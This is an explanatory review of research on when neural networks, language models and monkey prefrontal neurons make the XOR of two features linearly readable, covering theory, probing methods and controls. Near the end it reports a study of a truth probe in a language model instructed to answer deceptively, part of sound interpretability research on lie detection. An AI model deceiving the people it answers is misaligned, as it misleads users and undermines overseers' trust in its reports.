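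Alleman and colleagues also found the pattern in a small convolutional network and in ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image classifier. They trained both on the image collections CIFAR-10 and STL-10, pairing the ten classes to form five labels. The effect had the same direction in every case but varied in size. The weight-update analysis covers one hidden layer with a frozen readout, so these results don't establish that the same mechanism produces the pattern in these networks.

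### Theory for wide networks

In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) derive a similar contrast for infinitely wide networks. They replace the frozen readout with one that is always optimal for the current hidden layer, which they consider more realistic. The targets encode two binary variables separately. With erf, which resembles tanh, the hidden units' weighted inputs end up nearly parallel for each variable, much as in a linear network. With ReLU, the result depends on the inputs. If both variables are equally strong, parallelism is perfect only if the inputs' interaction component is no stronger than either variable's own component. As the interaction component grows, the parallelism score falls towards −1.

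Yang and colleagues measure parallelism before and after the activation function, and prove that neither erf nor ReLU can move the score away from zero. The XOR shares calculated earlier for random units show how far the score can fall. If the weighted inputs are Gaussian and place the four clusters on a perfect square, the score before activation is 1. ReLU lowers it to (0.25 − 0.09)/(0.25 + 0.09), or about 0.47, while tanh leaves it at 1. Some of the gap that Alleman and colleagues measured could therefore come from ReLU itself, even if both networks had learned equivalent input weights.

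The same loss appears in a language model. Yang and colleagues replaced GELU with the identity function in one block of Gemma 4 E2B, an open model from Google. Parallelism rose for all 18 concepts they tested, each a relation between two languages, such as English and Spanish. Readouts trained on some word pairs became about one percentage point more accurate on other pairs.

### Weight decay can remove the difference

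Wang, Johnston and Fusi (2025) present the strongest challenge in *A mathematical theory for understanding when abstract representations emerge in neural networks*. They train both layers and the biases with a squared-error loss and weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights. If the inputs are uncorrelated, or if their strongest components match the labels, every global minimum of a ReLU network has a parallelism score of 1. The same holds for tanh as the width grows. Inputs with the same labels also merge into one point. In simulations with ReLU, gradient descent reached this geometry.

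For four perpendicular inputs and one label, this theorem implies that the best ReLU network discards both untrained labelings, the opposite of what Alleman and colleagues observed at δ = 1. Weight decay favours merging two specialized units into one because the single unit needs a smaller sum of squared weights. If each centre has length L and both layers are penalized equally, one unit that outputs the right value at both p₁ and p₂ needs a sum of at least 2√2/L, while two specialized units need at least 4/L, about 41% more. The update rule behind the specialization result has no such penalty, so it gives no advantage to replacing two units with one.

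The conflict occurs only at one end of the δ range. Below δ = 1, the component of the inputs that matches the label is weaker than the others, so Wang and colleagues' guarantee no longer applies. Yang and colleagues derive a limit for ReLU at δ = 1, where all components are equally strong. Both theories therefore allow ReLU layers to keep input structure in tasks closer to XOR. Repeating the δ experiment with weight decay on both layers would show how much of the contrast remains in those tasks.

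### Differences between single units

The activation function can change what single units do even when the overall geometry is the same. At the minima that Wang and colleagues describe, each ReLU unit responds to one value of one label, while tanh units generally mix several labels.

Van Meegen and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Coding schemes in neural networks learning classification tasks*, found a related difference in wide networks trained on perpendicular inputs with random classes. With sigmoid-like units, large groups responded to the classes in the same way. With ReLU, a few very active units carried the class information, and the activity of the rest varied little with class. The kernels were similar in both cases, so kernel alignment would barely reflect the difference. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky think these patterns depend on weight decay whose strength is adjusted to the size of the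 training set.

Recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves over time, show similar effects. Tolmachev and Engel (2025), in *Single-Unit Activations Confer Inductive Biases for Emergent Circuit Solutions to Cognitive Tasks*, report that the activation function affects both the selectivity of single units and the geometry of the whole population. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) compares softplus and tanh networks trained on 11 cognitive tasks. The softplus networks had separate groups of units for different functions. In the tanh networks, the same separation appeared only when the units' activity was rotated or recombined. A tanh network may therefore still have separate functions even if its individual units look unstructured.

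Conversely, networks with different geometry can compute the same function. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, trained ReLU networks with two hidden units on XOR and found six solutions in two families. The matrices of inner products were almost uncorrelated between the families. Wider networks can have matrices that differ this much even when they compute the same function. For instance, multiplying a ReLU unit's input weights and bias by 10 and dividing its readout weight by 10 leaves every output unchanged, but makes that unit's contribution to the inner products 100 times larger.

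Alleman and colleagues froze the readout weights at ±1. This prevents the rescaling and makes their comparison between networks cleaner, but it also excludes solutions that ordinary training could reach. Theiss and colleagues prove that choosing the weights with the smallest sum of squares can restore a unique geometry, and all six of their XOR solutions meet the conditions for this.

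## Testing whether a trained network or brain makes XOR readable

In a trained network or a brain, each of the four feature combinations produces a cloud of activity vectors, one per input, rather than a single point chosen by hand. Researchers see only a sample from each cloud. To test whether XOR is readable, they usually train a linear readout, called a probe, on the recorded activity and measure how often it predicts XOR correctly on new inputs.

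### A probing procedure

A test that guards against the common mistakes has six steps.

1. Choose two binary features that probes can already read from the activity, preferably a pair whose XOR has no meaning of its own.
2. Collect equal numbers of inputs for each of the four combinations.
3. Divide each combination into training and test inputs, and keep near-copies of an input on the same side.
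4. Fit one linear probe for each feature and one for their XOR.
5. Compare the XOR probe's test accuracy with 75%, the most a readout can reach if the two features' effects simply add, and with its accuracy on shuffled labels.
6. Report the margin or the length of the weight vector for all three probes.

As a negative control, *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) maps two ±1 inputs into 64 dimensions with a random affine map, which cannot make XOR linearly readable. Over five runs, a linear probe averaged 50.1% accuracy rather than 75%, because the best fit on balanced corners has zero weights, as in the earlier least-squares case. A quadratic probe, which also receives products of pairs of coordinates, scored 100% on the same data. This probe computes the product of the inputs itself, so its success shows only that both inputs are present.

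Randomly splitting the data into training and test sets can push a probe's accuracy below 50%. If the full dataset is exactly balanced, any combination of input values with extra examples in the training set has too few in the test set. A probe that finds no real signal tends to predict whichever label was more common in training, and that label is then less common in the test set. Splitting every combination in the same proportion prevents this.

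Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, shows how to use shuffled labels to measure how high a score can get by luck. Vicidomini looked for a direction that separates true from false sentences in the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, using pairs such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". He swapped the labels at random within the pairs 200 times and repeated the whole analysis each time, including the choice of the best of 29 layers. The score was the AUC, the probability that a random true sentence scores higher than a random false one. The real labels gave an AUC of 0.938. Shuffled labels averaged 0.588 instead of 0.5, and 5% of the runs exceeded 0.664, because choosing the best of many layers favors lucky scores. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) reports a single shuffled-label accuracy, 48.75%, which is a useful check for leaks but doesn't show how high a score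 can get by luck.

Accuracy is also a poor measure of the XOR signal's strength. Suppose XOR shifts the activity by |Δ|/4 in either direction along an axis on which the single features have no effect, and the noise on that axis is normal with standard deviation σ. The best probe is then correct with probability Φ(|Δ|/(4σ)), where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution. A shift of 2σ gives 97.7% accuracy, whether the single features shift the activity by 2σ or by 200σ. Comparing the three probes' margins reveals the difference.

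### False positives and exact checks

Cover's theorem implies that a probe with at least as many dimensions as training examples can almost always fit every training label, even when the labels are meaningless. Perfect training accuracy is then no evidence that XOR is readable, and only accuracy on the test inputs counts.

A third feature correlated with XOR is harder to catch because it also raises test accuracy. If 90% of the inputs where XOR is true are long sentences and 90% of the others are short, a probe that detects only sentence length scores 90%. Researchers can balance length within each combination of the two input features, or test only on inputs where length predicts the wrong XOR value. *Beyond Fixed Directions* also fits a classifier to the word frequencies of its prompts, which shows how much of a result the vocabulary alone could explain.

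Where researchers record the activity also matters. Vicidomini ends every sentence with a period and records there. Before the first layer, a period has the same activity whatever came before it, so the AUC has to be 0.5. Recording at the last word instead, also before the first layer, gave an average AUC of 0.534 across six models.

A linear program can test whether a set of recorded vectors is exactly separable. With class labels y = ±1, it searches for weights w and a constant b such that y(w·h + b) ≥ 1 for every recorded vector h. If no solution exists, the convex hulls of the two classes share a point, and no linear readout can classify every example correctly. A hard-margin support vector machine finds the shortest w that meets the same constraints, and its margin is 1/‖w‖. Neither test means much unless the examples outnumber the dimensions by well over two to one, since random labels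 are often separable below that ratio.

The interaction contrast Δ provides a check that doesn't require fitting a probe. It can be estimated from the average activity for each combination, but with n examples per combination, noise adds 4/n times the total variance within a combination to the estimate's squared length, on average. Taking the dot product of two estimates, each from a separate half of the data, removes this bias. If the dot product is clearly above zero, there is an interaction, and the span test given earlier then shows whether the average activity makes XOR readable.

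### Arbitrary pairs of features in a language model

*Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) discusses Sam Marks's 2024 observation that probes often find directions for the XOR of two features inside language models. This is surprising when the XOR has no apparent use.

The main experiment gave LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, true and false statements about which country a city is in. Half of the statements contained "not". Half began with "Alice:" and the rest with "Bob:". Probes were given the model's activity after layer 14 at the period ending each statement. They were trained on 80% of the statements and tested on the rest. They reached perfect or nearly perfect accuracy on XORs, including "begins with Alice" XOR "contains not", which there is no obvious reason for the model to compute.

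There were about 3,000 statements and 5,120 dimensions, so the probes could have fitted any training labels. Test accuracy is therefore better evidence than training accuracy. With some 600 test statements, the accuracy of a probe limited to 75% would vary by only about 2 percentage points by chance. Any leak from splitting a statement and its negation across the training and test sets would have lowered the score, because both began with the same name and so had opposite XOR labels.

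One control subtracted the average activity separately from the statements with and without "not". Linear probes could then no longer read "not", but they could still read the XOR. This requires the effect of "Alice" to point in different directions with and without "not", so the contrast is not zero. Linear probes could also read XORs in random text ending in "true" or "false" followed by "banana" or "shed".

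Informal follow-ups gave weaker results. On product reviews, probes of a different model predicted each of two features with over 90% accuracy but their XOR with at most 75%. The author had low confidence in this result. In Pythia-70m, a much smaller model, XOR accuracy passed 75% only in the last layer, at step 16,000 of training. The effect is real in at least one large model, but its extent is unclear.

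### Why a model might contain unneeded XORs

Models may represent XORs because they are useful. If a model represents two features and their XOR along independent directions, later layers can read every function of the two features linearly. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) tracks when XOR becomes readable in a small transformer trained on a cellular automaton, a row of cells in which each cell is repeatedly updated to the parity of itself and its two neighbours. After the first layer, neighbouring cells were partly readable, but accuracy for XOR was still at chance. It rose to 98.4% after the second layer.

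A model can't compute every combination in advance in this way. A theorem of Jürgen Forster implies that making all the XORs of n features readable at once, including those of three or more features, takes at least about 2^(n/2) dimensions. LLaMA-2-13B has 5,120 dimensions, which is too few for 25 or more features. There are far fewer XORs of pairs, so a model could still compute many of them in case they prove useful.

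Another explanation is that XOR becomes readable by accident. Three random ReLU units usually make the XOR of two inputs readable, so a large network might do the same without any training pressure. Results from a version of LLaMA-2-13B with shuffled weights count against this, because probes could still read "Alice" and "not" but did not exceed 75% accuracy on their XOR. A simulation with random ReLU layers suggests why. XOR was unreadable when each feature appeared in one input coordinate among many, and readable when the input contained many copies of each feature. By the earlier kernel argument, a random layer can represent a smaller share of each pair's product when there are more independent inputs. Copies reduce the number of independent inputs, so the layer can represent a larger share for each pair.

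Training could also produce XORs as a by-product. A model computes many useful nonlinear features, some of which will correlate slightly with "both present", and a probe can add up these weak signals. This would explain why shuffling the weights destroys the XOR, though near-perfect accuracy would need many such features or very little noise.

Interference between features could make XOR readable, but only weakly. An attention head, the part of a transformer that moves information between words, has a fixed amount of attention to distribute. If one head carries both features, it may carry less of the first when the second is present. The first feature's effect on the network's activations then depends slightly on the second, and any systematic dependence of this kind creates a direction from which XOR can be read.

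### Probes trained with one feature held fixed

Readable XORs could make ordinary probes unreliable. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for feature a on inputs where feature b never changes. On those inputs, a and the XOR of a and b carry the same information, so a probe that learned the XOR would fit the training data perfectly. It would then give the wrong answer whenever b had its other value.

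In practice, a probe learns a mixture of the two. Take the activity (x₁, x₂, c·x₁x₂), where c is the strength of the XOR direction relative to a single feature. If x₂ = 1 throughout training, the probe with the largest margin has weights proportional to (1, 0, c). At x₂ = −1, its total is x₁(1 − c²), compared with x₁(1 + c²) in training. The result depends only on c:

- Below 1, every answer is still right, with a smaller margin.
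- At exactly 1, the total is always zero and the probe is useless.
- Above 1, every answer is wrong.

With c = 0.3, the probe keeps 83% of its margin, so the worry is serious only if XOR directions are about as strong as the features. In LLaMA-2-13B, they were weaker. The direction along which activity varied most corresponded to "not", and the third to "Alice", while their XOR became visible only from about the sixth direction onwards. A truth probe trained on statements beginning with "Alice:" also worked on those beginning with "Bob:".

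### Four classes of ReLU unit

Newgas describes a mechanism that would make XORs readable but weak. The network receives 100 inputs, each 0 or 1, and only three are 1 at a time. One layer of 1,000 ReLU units has to support a linear readout of the AND of every pair of inputs. There are 4,950 pairs, so the pairs have to share units.

After training, each unit's weights took only two values, about 0.1 for roughly three quarters of the inputs and about −0.25 for the rest, with no visible pattern. For any pair of inputs v₁ and v₂, the units therefore fall into four classes. Class A units have the positive weight on both inputs, B1 units on v₁ only, B2 units on v₂ only, and C units on neither. With a bias of 0.05 and the other inputs ignored, their outputs are as follows.

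| Class | Neither input on | Only v₁ on | Only v₂ on | Both on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| B1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| C | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The four rows are linearly independent, so a weighted sum of them can produce any function of the two inputs:

- AND = 4A − 4B1 − 4B2 + 4C
- v₁ = 4A + (8/3)B1 − 4B2 − (8/3)C
- XOR = (20/3)B1 + (20/3)B2 − (40/3)C

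Newgas's printed formula for v₁ swaps B1 and B2, so it gives v₂ instead. XOR doesn't use class A, whose contrast is zero at this bias. XOR's weight vector has a length of 16.3, compared with 6.8 for v₁, a ratio of 2.4. Adding a constant term to the readout reduces this ratio to about 2.

Newgas concludes that typical regularization, which penalizes large weights, will steer a probe towards the single feature. This can be checked from the table with a probe for v₁ trained at v₂ = 0, using the difference between the two class-output vectors as weights and the midpoint as threshold. In training, the totals are 0.005 and 0.030, so the threshold is 0.0175. When v₂ = 1, the totals are 0.0075 and 0.025, so the probe still classifies both inputs correctly. If each class is counted by its number of units, the totals stay in the right order, but the input (0, 1) falls almost exactly on the threshold.

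The inputs left out of the table act as noise. Averaging over the many units in each class keeps this noise small as long as few inputs are active. With ten or more active inputs, training began to shift towards cruder solutions, some of which just added the two inputs and had no contrast. Freezing the first layer at random weights gave a similar pattern of readouts with a somewhat higher loss. Random first-layer weights are therefore enough to make XOR readable in this sparse setting, although shuffled weights were not enough in the language model.

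*Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem*, an informal account of the same work, adds that a probe can read the XOR of one input from each of two unrelated problems if the problems share the units to average out noise. It acknowledges that there is only indirect evidence for such a circuit in a real language model.

### Truth and negation

Some XORs are strongly represented inside language models because they have a meaning of their own. "Paris is in France" pairs a city with the right country, and "Paris is not in Spain" pairs it with the wrong one, yet both are true. A statement's truth is the XOR of "the pairing is right" and "the statement contains not". For any two features and their XOR, each of the three is the XOR of the other two, so whether the pairing is right is also the XOR of truth and negation. Which features are basic and which are derived therefore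 depends on what the model uses, not on the logic.

Vicidomini measured this case using true and false versions of each fact, in both affirmative and negated form. Let t_A be the average activity for true affirmative statements minus that for false affirmative ones, and t_N the same difference for negated statements. The interaction contrast of truth and negation is t_A − t_N. At layer 14 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a truth direction fitted to affirmative statements had an AUC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, which means it usually ranked false negated statements above true ones.

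The formula for probes with one feature held fixed explains the reversal. If t_A and t_N have equal length, the cosine of the angle between them is (1 − c²)/(1 + c²). Vicidomini found a cosine of −0.415, which corresponds to c ≈ 1.56, well above the threshold of 1. Fitting to both kinds of statement removed the reversal, and the direction t_A + t_N reached an AUC of 0.954 on negated statements.

The balance between the direction for truth itself and the direction that reverses under negation changes with depth. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, probed all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and the truth direction about 10%. At layer 12 each explained about 33%, and in the middle layers the truth direction explained more. Probes trained on affirmative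 statements had an AUC near 0 on negated ones between layers 4 and 10, but in later layers they worked on both.

Poulis and colleagues think the early probes capture surface features instead of truth. The order also fits a model that first recalls whether the city and country belong together and then combines this with "not". If so, the middle layers compute an XOR that the task requires. A probe's designer therefore can't assume that every XOR is weak, though these results don't show that arbitrary XORs are strong. It is safer to include both values of a suspected second feature in the training data.

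### Mixed selectivity in monkeys

Neuroscientists say that a neuron has mixed selectivity if it responds to more than one feature of a task. Only neurons with nonlinear mixed selectivity help with XOR, because a neuron that just adds up separate effects of the features has zero contrast.

In *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, Rigotti and colleagues (2013) studied 237 neurons from the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. The monkeys saw two objects in sequence and later had to recognize the sequence or reproduce it with eye movements. Twelve sequences and two tasks gave 24 conditions. Rigotti and colleagues estimated how many of the 2²⁴ possible two-class labellings of these conditions a linear readout could produce, rather than testing a single XOR. The count indicated a dimensionality close to the maximum when the monkeys answered correctly. On error trials the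 dimensionality fell, although the objects' identities were still readable, and the loss came from the nonlinear part of the responses. This links the nonlinear part to behaviour more closely than decoding alone does, but it is still a correlation.

Bernardi and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, used a task in which the correct response to each of four images depended on an unannounced context. Context, reward and response defined eight conditions, which can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways. Three of these divisions are the variables themselves, three are XORs of two variables, and one is the parity of all three. Linear readouts recovered most of the 35. A linear readout of context also worked on conditions it hadn't been trained on. If the activity had coded each of two variables in exactly the same way regardless of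 the other's value, their XOR would have been unreadable, so the coding must differ enough between conditions to leave some contrast between the XOR's two groups.

### Readable and used

A probe can decode information that a network never uses. The only way to tell whether the network uses it is to change the network's activity and see whether its behaviour changes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reports this test for a truth probe in Google's language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which was instructed to answer deceptively.

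They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activity as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of 16,384. They ranked the features once by how closely each aligned with the probe's weights, and again by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" responded to small changes in each feature. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings.

Tiwari and colleagues then removed groups of features from the activity. Removing features that ranked high on both lists reversed 13% of the answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Removing features that ranked high only on the probe's list reversed about 6%, and removing random features reversed 1%. Removing the probe-only features changed the probe's reading by 24%, compared with 5% for the shared features. The model kept answering "True" or "False" throughout, so the reversals did not come from a general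 breakdown.

Part of the gap arises because the shared features were chosen for their influence on the output. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half of the data and removed them on the other half, the figures were 12.2% for shared features, 8.5% for probe-only features and 1.0% for random ones. The order stayed the same, but the probe-only features seemed to have more effect than before. On 800 statements, removing 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", so the model lost evidence for "True" without becoming more honest.

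The same approach can directly test whether a model uses an XOR. In the ±1 coding, the average activity at each corner is a constant, plus an effect of x₁, plus an effect of x₂, plus x₁x₂Δ/4. Subtracting the last term from each activity vector leaves the average effects of the single features intact but turns the four averages into a parallelogram, from which no readout can recover XOR. If this changes the model's answers no more than a shift of the same length in a random direction does, the model was not using the XOR at that layer on that task.
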